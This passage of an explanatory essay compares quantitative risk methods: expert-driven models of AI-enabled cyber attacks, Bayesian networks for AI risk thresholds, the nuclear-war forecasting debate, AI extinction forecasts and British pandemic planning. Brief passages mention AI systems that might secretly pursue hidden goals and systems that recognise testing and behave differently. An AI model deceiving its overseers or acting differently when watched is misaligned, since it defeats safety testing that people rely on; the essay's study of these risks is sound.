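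Next, they estimate the damage that would occur without AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review. To test the review, they altered three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, and sent the model to one of their reviewers, who objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, and noticing planted errors doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

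The fourth step is to choose evidence of what AI systems can do, mostly benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In the fifth, experts judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the experts' ranges.

### Nine cyber attack models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They range from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a leading state's best unit stealing military designs. Two involve ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment, and two involve attacks on electricity suppliers.

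They looked at about two dozen benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the tasks were multiple-choice questions or an AI marked the answers. They used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which tests AI systems on real software flaws that companies have paid rewards for. They then compared three levels of AI help for the attacker: none, the best systems available in October 2025, and a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in both sets. The best systems of October 2025 had solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. AI systems have become considerably more capable since then, so the middle level no longer represents current AI.

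In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. With the hypothetical system, it was significantly higher still. The increase wasn't consistently larger for amateurs or for professionals. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor.

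Murray and colleagues divide the increase among the factors using Shapley values, which assign each factor its average effect over all the orders in which the factors could be added. Because the factors multiply, this amounts to comparing their logarithms. In the invented example above, the success rate accounts for 40% of the increase, the number of attempts for 27%, the number of groups for 22% and the damage per success for 11%.

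The largest increase at the October 2025 level was for the amateur's fraudulent emails. This is also one of the results the benchmarks support least, because neither tests how well an AI can deceive people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say they assume that success at the technical tasks gives some indication of other skills.

The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of the explanation was that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The other part may be an artefact of how the models handle ranges. Where a quantity has no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

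(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

Suppose that without AI the most likely damage from an attack is $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $21 million and a mean of $5 million. If an estimator thinks AI would raise the most likely damage to $2.2 million, but gives a range of only $1 million to $4 million, the mean falls to $2.3 million. The model then shows AI reducing the average damage, even though the estimator thinks a typical attack would do more. Murray and colleagues found that their estimators often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the ones they started from.

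Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI system, supplied the estimates for eight of the nine models while playing five invented experts. Nine human experts supplied them for the other model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. Claude also estimated that model, and the human panel expected a much larger increase in damage than Claude did, in places more than ten times as large. The average of the human panel's results lay above the range containing the middle half of them because a few very large values dominated it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

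Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. If safeguards stopped some attackers, an analyst could multiply the result by the chance of getting past the safeguards. Defenders in the models don't respond to the new attacks, because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI before defenders do.

The top event in the nuclear tree had never happened, whereas criminals attack companies every year, so there are at least some data on the damage that the cyber models measure. A catastrophe in these models would be a rare attack with enormous damage, and Murray and colleagues say their method handles such cases poorly because experts find it hard to estimate extreme outcomes. The spread in the results shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage. It doesn't give the chance that damage in a particular year will exceed, say, $100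 billion, although the methodology paper describes claims of that kind as a goal.

Uplift also can't be used as a measure when the starting rate is zero. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today and AI makes such attacks possible, multiplying today's rate still gives zero, so the analyst has to estimate the new rate from scratch. Murray and colleagues call this a different modelling challenge.

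### A network for a risk threshold

AI companies publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which they would add safeguards or hold back a system. These thresholds are often defined by phrases such as "meaningful" help to an attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such phrases with probabilities from a Bayesian network.

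One network model starts from a sample threshold, which is crossed if AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or causes some other rapid or dramatic change in the threats they face. The model divides this into measurable variables, such as the number of fraudulent emails, how convincing they are, and how well filters work. The network's final node represents the threshold itself, and its states might be low, medium, high and intolerable risk.

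The inputs are test results, reports of real attacks, historical data and expert opinion. Analysts can combine opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small number of past cases. Suppose an expert thinks an event happens 30% of the time, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of ten cases. The opinion then counts as three events in ten cases. If researchers later observe 50 events in 100 real cases, the combined estimate is 53 in 110, or 48%. The opinion affects the estimate less as evidence accumulates.

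Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, but they report no probability that AI has crossed the threshold. They instead give figures from other research that could serve as inputs. In an experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024), 54% of people clicked on links in personalised emails produced by an AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails without flagging any genuine ones.

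A simple calculation with these figures, which Jackson and colleagues don't make, shows why they want attack and defence in the same model. Suppose a share q of recipients has a filter that works as well as the one in the study. The chance that an AI-written email succeeds is then

0.54 × (1 − 0.9725q)

This falls below 12%, the rate for ordinary phishing with no filter, once about 80% of recipients have the filter. An analyst who knew only how persuasive the AI is could not tell whether people are more likely to be deceived than before. The calculation assumes that the filter catches the most convincing emails as often as the clumsy ones. In a network, an analyst could add an arrow from email quality to the filter and give a separate detection rate for each level of quality.

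An analyst could also run a finished network backwards to find which combination of developments would most likely explain a crossed threshold, or change one variable at a time to see which defence would help most. This is still a proposal, and Jackson and colleagues write that there is no standard way to turn an AI system's test results into the probabilities a network needs.

### Risk in bands

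In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues begin earlier in the process, with the search for hazards. They direct assessors to systematically examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and access allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, assessors consider how the system could cause harm by doing something well or by doing it badly. They then trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms, much as in an event tree, and backwards from the harms to features of the system, much as in a fault tree.

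Murray and colleagues suggest estimating likelihood as the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. To take invented figures, if an AI certainly has some capability, the chance of misuse is 1% and the chance of harm from misuse is 10%, the result is 0.1%. The assessor places that number in a broad band of likelihood instead of reporting it, then combines the band with a band of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to find one of ten risk levels. A report card lists the levels.

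The bands span whole orders of magnitude, which makes sense when nobody can defend a more exact figure, but it can still be unclear which band an estimate near an edge belongs in. If each band covers a factor of ten and estimates can fall anywhere within one, doubling an estimate would move it into the next band about 30% of the time.

Murray and colleagues praise the search for hazards as systematic but say it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. In the September 2026 workshop paper, which drew on a meeting of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues treat the search as a starting point from which analysts could build either scenarios or networks.

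### What divides scenarios from networks

People who developed each method, including Murray, wrote the workshop paper comparing the two. They say the scenario method follows particular attacks in detail, while the network method prioritises how the whole system of AI capabilities, attackers and defences fits together.

| | Scenario method | Network method |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A type of attacker, target and attack | A threshold for unacceptable risk |
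| Main output | Expected damage per year | Probability of crossing the threshold |
| Defences | Fixed | Variables in the network |
| Results so far | Nine cyber models | An illustrative structure for phishing |

The nine cyber models are Bayesian networks too, so the difference isn't really about which diagram to draw. In each model, the benchmark scores have arrows to the steps of the attack and to the other factors. The scores have the same role as "crisis" in the earlier warning-system example, because a more capable AI raises the chance of success at many steps together. Each run of the simulation also draws all its values from the same expert, so it doesn't combine one expert's high estimate of AI's help at one step with another expert's low estimate at the next.

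The cyber networks contain only enough information to calculate the chance that an entire attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues say the networks can't be used to calculate, for example, the chance that one step succeeded given that another did. To work backwards from an incident, an analyst would need the fuller tables that the network method calls for, which require many more estimates.

Feedback is a problem for both. When more companies install good email filters, criminals change their emails, the companies update their filters, and so on. A standard Bayesian network can't contain such a loop, but an extended version can repeat the variables for each period, so that February's attacks affect March's defences, which affect April's attacks. Ten variables then become 120 over a year, and someone has to estimate how each side reacts.

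The scenario models also lack feedback loops, because their defenders do not adapt. Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots, and suggest either rebuilding them often or simulating many individual attackers and defenders who react to each other. They doubt the field has the resources to keep up.

They expect analysts to need several models. A model for deciding whether AI has crossed a threshold should be most accurate near the threshold, while a model for choosing defences has to represent how those defences work. Two models could disagree about the yearly damage but agree on which defence would reduce it most, which may be enough to choose one. That agreement would be weaker evidence if the same experts had supplied the inputs to both models.

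In the threshold paper, Jackson and colleagues reject two older methods too quickly. They say Monte Carlo simulation usually needs established historical data, but Barrett and colleagues used it in 2013 with almost no data on some inputs, and Murray and colleagues use it with expert estimates. Jackson and colleagues also criticise fault trees as static, but they acknowledge that someone has to keep revising a network's structure as well as its numbers.

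### Loss of control

Most of the models with numbers are about human misuse. The nine cyber models and the phishing network all have a human attacker. Murray and colleagues also describe an estimate by John Halstead and Luca Righetti of how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI gave more people the necessary skills.

Neither the scenario method nor the network method has produced a probability that people will lose control of an AI system. Jackson and colleagues still describe research on catastrophic AI risk as mainly qualitative in the workshop paper. Carlsmith's six probabilities come much closer to providing such an estimate, but they are one person's judgments and include no test results or incident data.

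Murray and colleagues want their method to cover loss of control, but so far they have tested it mainly on cyber attacks. They note that loss of control has no baseline without AI, so an analyst would have to estimate the entire risk instead of the increase from AI. There are also no criminals to count, so the analyst would have to replace the first two factors, perhaps with the number of AI systems in use and how often each has an opportunity to do serious harm. For the steps in between, the cyber models rely on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. Jackson and colleagues say that nothing equivalent exists for loss of control.

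Some researchers have tried to attach probabilities to safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe to use in a particular setting. Balesni and colleagues (2024) considered safety cases for AI systems that might secretly pursue their own goals. As in Carlsmith's chain, the probabilities are multiplied, but here multiplying them makes safety harder to establish. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%. To be 99.9% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.99% confident in every claim.

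## The objection that these probabilities cannot be estimated

All the models described so far assume that an analyst can put a meaningful probability on an event that has never happened. Some specialists in nuclear weapons deny this. They give four reasons: there are no past cases to count, the outcome depends on what a few people decide, a number looks more precise than it is, and nothing that happens later can show that the estimate was wrong.

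### Four arguments from the nuclear debate

In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, commentators published estimates of the chance that it would use a nuclear weapon. Pavel Podvig objected that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate how often they happen. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, held a similar view at the time, comparing the task to forecasting a modern American presidential election using only results from before 1804. The one war in which a country used nuclear weapons is little help, because Japan didn't know such weapons existed and so never had to decide whether to give in to a nuclear threat.

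Even a long list of nuclear wars might not be enough to estimate the probability of another, because the next one would depend on the choices of particular leaders. In Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* (October 2022), Amy Nelson and Alexander Montgomery argue that analysts can revise their own estimates as news comes in, but that they learn nothing from this about the actual probability of Vladimir Putin ordering a strike. Acton doubts that Putin himself knows what he would do if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea.

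Leaders also try harder to avoid war when it seems closer, often in private. Nelson and Montgomery think this biases estimates upwards, because outsiders hear every threat but see few of the efforts to de-escalate. For example, an analyst may raise an estimate each time Russia repeats the same threat. Engineers estimating how often valves fail don't have this problem, because the failure rate doesn't depend on how worried people are.

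Nelson and Montgomery call one of the 2022 estimates, 16.8%, "overly precise" and say that many foreign policy experts are far too confident. The survey by Senator Lugar that Barrett and colleagues used has a similar problem. Its report highlighted an average answer of 29% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. But Scouras points out in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021), which he edited for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, that the 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. He thinks the real finding was the lack of any consensus. He also noticed that people who estimate the chance of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism by intuition tend to say either 1% or 50%.

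Finally, Nelson and Montgomery say there is no way to decide between two people's estimates. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than one in a hundred. The peaceful outcome was at least 99% likely if Bundy was right and 50% to 67% likely if Kennedy was. It therefore favours Bundy's estimate by a factor of two at most, which is weak evidence when the estimates differ by a factor of at least 33.

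Nelson and Montgomery recommend thinking about possibilities instead of probabilities. They want analysts to identify the paths that could lead to nuclear use and look for ways to make each less attractive. For example, Western leaders could assure Putin that they don't intend to threaten his regime, while hinting that this might change if he used a nuclear weapon. Nelson and Montgomery also accept relative statements, such as that the danger is greater than it was yesterday. Their advice is sensible, but it still requires judging likelihood. They want governments to concentrate on the "most salient" paths, and it is hard to choose those without some idea of which are more probable.

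### What the National Academies concluded

In 2008 Hellman proposed that leading scientific and engineering bodies estimate how often nuclear deterrence would fail. According to Scouras, this eventually led Congress to require a study from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Its first phase produced *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The study committee, which included Scouras, reviewed the available methods but did not estimate the risk.

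The committee agreed with much of the sceptics' case. It found "a fundamental lack of direct evidence" about nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and said that analysts often have only experts' judgments for some parts of the problem. It contrasted nuclear war with earthquakes, because government policies directly affect the chance of war but not how often earthquakes happen. Experts disagree about whether building missile defences raises or lowers the chance of war.

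The committee also wrote that a figure for the overall risk "may have little or no policy relevance". But it saw more value in narrower questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to pick up radiation, or which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit and how often. It concluded that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to decision-makers than knowing the absolute risk.

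Comparisons can be easier because unknown quantities sometimes cancel out. Suppose the risk from false alarms is

alarms per year × chance that an alarm stays unresolved × chance that leaders launch

If one warning system would produce half as many false alarms as another, and nothing else differs, the risk from false alarms is half as large. This is true whether leaders would launch in response to 1% or 50% of false alarms, so an analyst can compare the two systems without estimating that percentage, the step with the least evidence.

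But the cancellation works only within one path to war. Halving false alarms reduces the total risk by 25% if they account for half of it, but by only 5% if they account for a tenth. The analyst therefore still has to estimate how much each path contributes to the total. The committee mentions a similar difficulty in comparing nuclear sites, because one site may be better protected against one kind of attack and another site against a different kind.

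A comparison also can't show whether a measure is worth the sacrifice it requires. Acton gives the example of helping Ukraine retake Crimea. He thinks supporting the operation is rational if the chance of Russia responding with nuclear weapons is 0.01%, but much harder to justify if it is 10%. A measure that halved the risk would prevent nuclear use in 5 cases out of 100,000 at the lower figure, and in 5 out of 100 at the higher one. Acton seems right on this point. Comparisons help governments choose between measures that require similar sacrifices, but governments also have to decide how much to give up for safety.

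### Replies from people who make estimates

By the time he gave that example, Acton had changed his mind about forecasting. He still thought it very difficult, but a year of war had convinced him that American officials were already doing it. Their fear of escalation, which had shaped their policy towards Ukraine, rested on assumptions about how likely nuclear use was. They couldn't avoid judging that risk by withdrawing support, because an emboldened Putin might then attack a NATO country. Acton concluded that officials should state their assumptions so that others could challenge them.

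He draws on a history of the Cuban missile crisis by James Blight and David Welch. Kennedy's advisers who wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba treated the chance of escalation as if it were zero, while their opponents treated the consequences of nuclear war as if they were infinite. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said he had rejected "probability logic" in favour of "possibility logic", since even one bomb on an American city would be too many. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which cites the same history, argues that forecasting influences policy whether or not decision-makers call it forecasting.

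Scouras similarly notes that Ronald Reagan, George W. Bush and Barack Obama justified very different policies partly by the danger of nuclear use: Reagan's missile defence programme, Bush's doctrine of pre-emptive attack and Obama's call for a world without nuclear weapons. Officials sometimes use explicit numbers too. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, notes that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

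This reply shows that leaders can't avoid judging likelihoods, but not that anyone can judge them well. Writing guesses down lets two officials who disagree find out whether they differ over, say, Putin's intentions or what would happen after a first strike, though it adds no information to the guesses themselves.

Hellman responds more directly to the lack of past cases. He compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. The coin has landed on tails every time, but in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, it wobbled on its edge first. He argues that analysts should count such near misses as well as the outcomes.

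Hellman's example from engineering is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Before July 2000 no passenger had died in a Concorde crash. That month a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Analysts could therefore have measured how often tyres failed and punctured a tank, and used fires on other aircraft to estimate the chances of a fire and then a crash. Hellman thinks that such a study might well have grounded the fleet. This is easier to say in hindsight, since Concorde also had cracked wings and many engine problems that could have drawn analysts' attention away from the tyres.

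The method is harder to apply to people. During the Cuban crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's captain reportedly ordered the crew to arm the torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests about 25% as a reasonable probability that the torpedo would be used, because one of the two officers wanted to use it. Two officers are a very small sample, and it isn't clear why one in two should become 25% instead of 50% or 5%. Scouras, who is sympathetic to Hellman's project, accepts that probabilistic risk assessment is far less developed for problems in which people can adapt and analysts can't list all their choices in advance.

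Nelson and Montgomery report a different answer to the problem of human decisions from Seth Baum, who helped build the 2013 model. He replied to Podvig that probabilities need not come from counting past events. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how confident someone is, given the evidence they have. A 5% chance that Putin will order a strike then describes the analyst's uncertainty, so it doesn't matter that Putin isn't a random process. But this makes it less clear why anyone else should adopt the analyst's number.

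### How much a rough estimate can settle

Hellman responds to the complaint about precision by arguing that a very rough estimate can still be useful. If deterrence failed at a rate of one in 100 million a year, which he compares to the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction, the risk would be acceptable. If it failed at 1% a year, a child born today would have a 57% chance of experiencing a nuclear war over an 85-year lifetime. An analyst can distinguish between these cases without knowing whether the rate is 1% or 2%.

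He reaches 1% by ruling out the figures on either side. A rate of 10% a year is probably too high because, as of 2021, the world had gone 66 years without a nuclear war since both superpowers built large arsenals, and the chance of that at such a rate would have been about 0.1%. The test that Barrett and colleagues used rejects any constant rate above about 4.4% a year after 66 years without a war.

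The lower limit is weaker. Hellman thinks 0.1% a year is too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before war became likely. There was one major crisis in those 66 years, so he would expect about 15 in a thousand years, and he thinks that at least one would probably end in nuclear war. This depends on how dangerous each crisis is, which is what Kennedy and Bundy disagreed about:

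| Chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear war | Yearly rate, with one crisis every 66 years | Chance of at least one war in 15 crises |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy) | 0.015% | 14% |
| 6.6% (needed to reach Hellman's lower limit) | 0.1% | 64% |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower figure) | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| 50% (Kennedy's higher figure) | 0.8% | More than 99.9% |

With Bundy's figure, the yearly rate from crises like the Cuban one is about a seventh of Hellman's lower limit. Hellman could reply that Bundy was too optimistic, as shown by the submarine and other incidents that Kennedy and Bundy didn't know about when they made their estimates. Hellman may be right, but that reply is still a judgment about one crisis.

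Scouras also defends wide ranges. If experts are honest about their uncertainty, their estimate may range from very low to high. He thinks such a range would be useful because it would undermine the common belief that the risk of global nuclear war is certainly low.

Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose that a nuclear war would do $10 trillion of damage and that a safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of war by a tenth. If the safeguard costs $500 million a year, it is worth buying whenever the yearly chance of war is above 0.05%. Hellman's limits of 0.1% and 10% are both above that, so anyone who accepts them doesn't need a better estimate. If the safeguard costs $20 billion a year, the break-even point is 2%, which falls inside Hellman's range, so a better estimate is needed. If Bundy's figure is possible, even the $500 million safeguard might not be worth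 buying.

Scoblic and Mandel (2022), writing for CNN about Ukraine, suggest another way to make a decision without knowing the true probability. Someone who is very worried can assume a probability near the worst case, such as a 95% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons, and check whether a policy still seems wise. If it does, the uncertainty is no reason to reject the policy. If it doesn't, the decision depends on the true probability, which is still unknown.

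### The same dispute over AI

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, using a reliable theory, or relying on personal judgment, but that all three fail for the risk of human extinction from AI.

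People have compared AI catastrophe to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast AI with asteroid impacts, where theory makes an estimate possible. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often impacts much larger than any they have seen will occur. Nobody knows of a comparable relationship between small AI accidents and the loss of control over an AI system.

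The estimates therefore have to rest on judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records on other questions. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

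Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can tell which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast different sets of events, reliably showing that the one without this limit is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

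The numbers are so large because those scores mix rare events with common ones. An evaluator could look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%, whose true chances in the example average 0.5%. Out of 2,000 such events, about 10 would happen, rather than the 20 implied by the forecasts. If 1% were correct, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer would be only about 1%. A few thousand forecasts could therefore reveal the error, but they would have to concern rare events that people can check within a few years, such as a particular government falling in a given month. Skill at those questions might not carry over to forecasting extinction, so this part of the objection still holds.

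Critics also think that scoring rules encourage inflated estimates. Under a logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event no chance suffers an infinite penalty if it happens, so someone with a wide range of estimates has a reason to choose the higher end. But the best answer under that rule is the average of the range. For a forecaster who thinks that one in a million and 1% are equally plausible, the average is about 0.5%, which is close to the higher figure. Averaging is the correct way to combine the two possibilities, so the high result isn't evidence of bias.

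Their last argument is that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it must be able to explain the estimates it acts on. Restricting the release of open AI models, for example, would burden the companies and individuals who benefit from them. They don't object to academics making forecasts, and think forecasts may help companies. They advise governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks.

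Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay. He agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as the essay claims, likely to make the danger worse. Englander concludes only that uncertainty alone doesn't favour leaving AI unrestricted, not that governments should restrict it.

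Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that whoever wants to restrict others must justify the restriction. This is a reasonable principle about the burden of proof, but people who think extinction is a serious possibility may want to place that burden on AI developers instead. A researcher on the MTAIR project, in a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, suggests starting from the decision. People care about the probability of catastrophe mainly because a higher one would make them accept larger sacrifices to reduce it, so analysts should first ask at what probability each policy becomes worthwhile. As in the nuclear safeguard example, a cheap measure might be worthwhile at any plausible probability, while an expensive one remains in dispute.

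### Alarm records and repeated tests

The objection about past cases is stronger for loss of control over AI than for nuclear war. Nuclear analysts have counts of false alarms, published accounts of how warnings reach the president, and several decades in which a war could have happened but didn't, which limits how high the risk could be. There is no such record for the kind of AI systems that Carlsmith described, so there is no similar limit on their risk. The objection is weaker for AI misuse, where some data exist. Someone could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about extinction and still find SaferAI's models of cyber attacks useful.

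The nuclear record is also becoming less relevant. Bunn notes that nine states now have nuclear weapons, that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and that armed forces already use AI widely. Sixty-six years of mostly two-sided deterrence may provide little evidence about a crisis among three nuclear powers whose leaders receive advice from AI systems.

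A developer can put the same AI system in the same simulated situation thousands of times, whereas no one can rerun the Cuban missile crisis to see how often Kennedy would have ordered an air strike. If the system never does anything dangerous in n independent runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of its doing so in that situation is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 runs. Repeated testing therefore partly answers the argument about unpredictable decisions.

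The limit on the failure rate may still be too high, since a 0.1% rate would mean 1,000 failures if people put the system in the tested situation a million times. The tests also have to resemble real use, and a system that can tell when someone is testing it might behave differently at other times. Each new version needs new tests. Repeated testing also can't show whether a company will release a system despite bad results, or whether a government will step in. A few people make those decisions, and analysts have no better way to estimate them than they have for a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons.

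## Planning for a single reasonable worst case: British pandemic risk assessment

Emergency planners have to decide how many hospital beds, vaccines and generators to pay for while the probabilities of disasters are still disputed. One approach is to prepare for a reasonable worst case, without mapping every path to the disaster or calculating how likely each path is.

The British government has produced national risk assessments since 2005 and bases their entries on reasonable worst cases. In 2020 a real pandemic gave this method a test that no model of nuclear war or AI catastrophe has had.

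### Writing and scoring the scenario

The main document, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. The government publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register, for businesses, charities and emergency planners. The July 2026 edition has 95 entries.

Each risk has a lead department, which for pandemics is the Department of Health and Social Care. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials consult experts, write the scenario, and estimate its likelihood and impact before panels of specialists with independent chairs review the work. The scenario should be the worst plausible version of the risk, but the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) excludes "highly unlikely extremes".

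Officials place the likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% or above 25%. The bands cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for attacks, because attackers can change their plans quickly. Officials score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the most severe consequences, whether for people's welfare, essential services, the economy or something else. They currently rate a pandemic as 5–25% likely, with a catastrophic impact. They also assign a likelihood band to the register's entry for nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies.

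Government departments use the scenarios to plan, and so do Local Resilience Forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and other local bodies. Different emergencies often have similar consequences, such as power cuts or large numbers of injured people, so the government maintains stockpiles and response teams that it can use in many of them.

### Why plan for one scenario?

A single scenario is simple enough for people to act on. A hospital manager can plan for half the population falling ill and 4% of those people needing a hospital bed, but can do little with a probability range whose upper end is 350 times its lower end, like the one Barrett and colleagues gave for inadvertent nuclear war.

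A single worst case also gives everyone the same scenario to plan for. According to an account published by the Emergency Planning College, the 2023 register was the first edition to match the classified assessment, including its worst cases. A water company or charity without access to secret documents could then prepare for the same emergency as a government department.

The probabilities can be rough, too. In 2018 a briefing for the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. At that rate, the chance of at least one pandemic in five years is 14%, which is in the 5–25% band. Two pandemics a century would give 10% and five would give 22%, so an analyst could be quite wrong about the rate without changing the band.

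But officials can't avoid small probabilities altogether, because they have to decide which risks to leave out. In 2014 and 2016 they excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. It is very hard to know whether the probability of something that has never happened is above or below that threshold, so the sceptics' objection still applies to the choice of scenarios.

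The likelihood and the impact may also describe different events. Hancock's briefing gave the 3% alongside a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths. The 3% was based on every pandemic in the century, however mild, whereas 750,000 deaths would require a very severe one. If one pandemic in three were that severe, the yearly chance of the worst case would be 1%.

Another reason to use a worst case is that a country ready for it should also be able to handle anything milder. This is true only when the milder emergency needs the same things in smaller amounts, as when a sea wall built for a five-metre surge also stops a three-metre one.

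### The planning figures and COVID-19

Before 2020, the assessments had two scenarios for infectious disease in people: an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of another new disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, gives the planning figures for both. In these figures, casualties are people who are harmed but survive.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
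|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The influenza figures fit a simple calculation in which half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those die. For 2019, 32.8 million people falling ill would mean 820,000 deaths. For the other scenario, officials used data from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus.

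The 2019 influenza scenario left out countermeasures because officials said their effect would depend on the virus. In the scenario for other diseases, however, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control.

COVID-19 was a coronavirus disease, like SARS, but it spread on the scale of pandemic influenza. It appears on the British death certificates of roughly 230,000 people who died by the end of 2023. That is more than a thousand times the 2019 worst-case figure for a new disease, and a little over a quarter of the figure for influenza.

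The influenza figure described an epidemic that nobody tried to stop, while the COVID-19 deaths occurred despite lockdowns, testing and eventually vaccines, so comparing the two doesn't show that the influenza figure was nearly four times too high. On paper, Britain had prepared for more deaths than it suffered, but it had done much less to prepare measures to reduce them.

### Relying on influenza

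The Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. Experts throughout the Western world had said so. The mistake was to assume that an influenza pandemic could represent all other pandemics. With no scenario for a large outbreak of any other disease, planners had little reason to think that such an outbreak might require different equipment and skills.

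In 2013 the health department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens called a new infectious disease "likely" and "probable", but said it couldn't suggest any further estimate of likelihood or impact. It gave no number, much as sceptics of nuclear forecasting recommend. The department still needed numbers for its scenario, and it took them from SARS alone, which the Inquiry called a significant error.

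Pages from the 2016 assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), show that officials considered an upper and a lower range around the influenza scenario. These ranges allowed for a larger or smaller influenza pandemic, but not for a different disease.

The assessments also referred repeatedly to a national plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for UK-wide plans for SARS or similar diseases, the government produced none, and the Inquiry was not satisfied that they had ever existed. It found only a 2003 interim plan from one health agency and another agency's internal plan for MERS, a related disease.

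Planning for the same worst case also spread the error across the UK's four governments, so they could all fail for the same reason, like the two warning checks with one power supply. Scotland produced its own risk assessment in 2018, but mostly by replacing British population figures with Scottish ones. Wales relied on the UK assessment, and Northern Ireland largely copied it.

### Planning for deaths instead of preventing them

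Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in three weeks. According to the Inquiry, when officials said the country was well prepared, they meant that it was prepared to cope with deaths on this scale.

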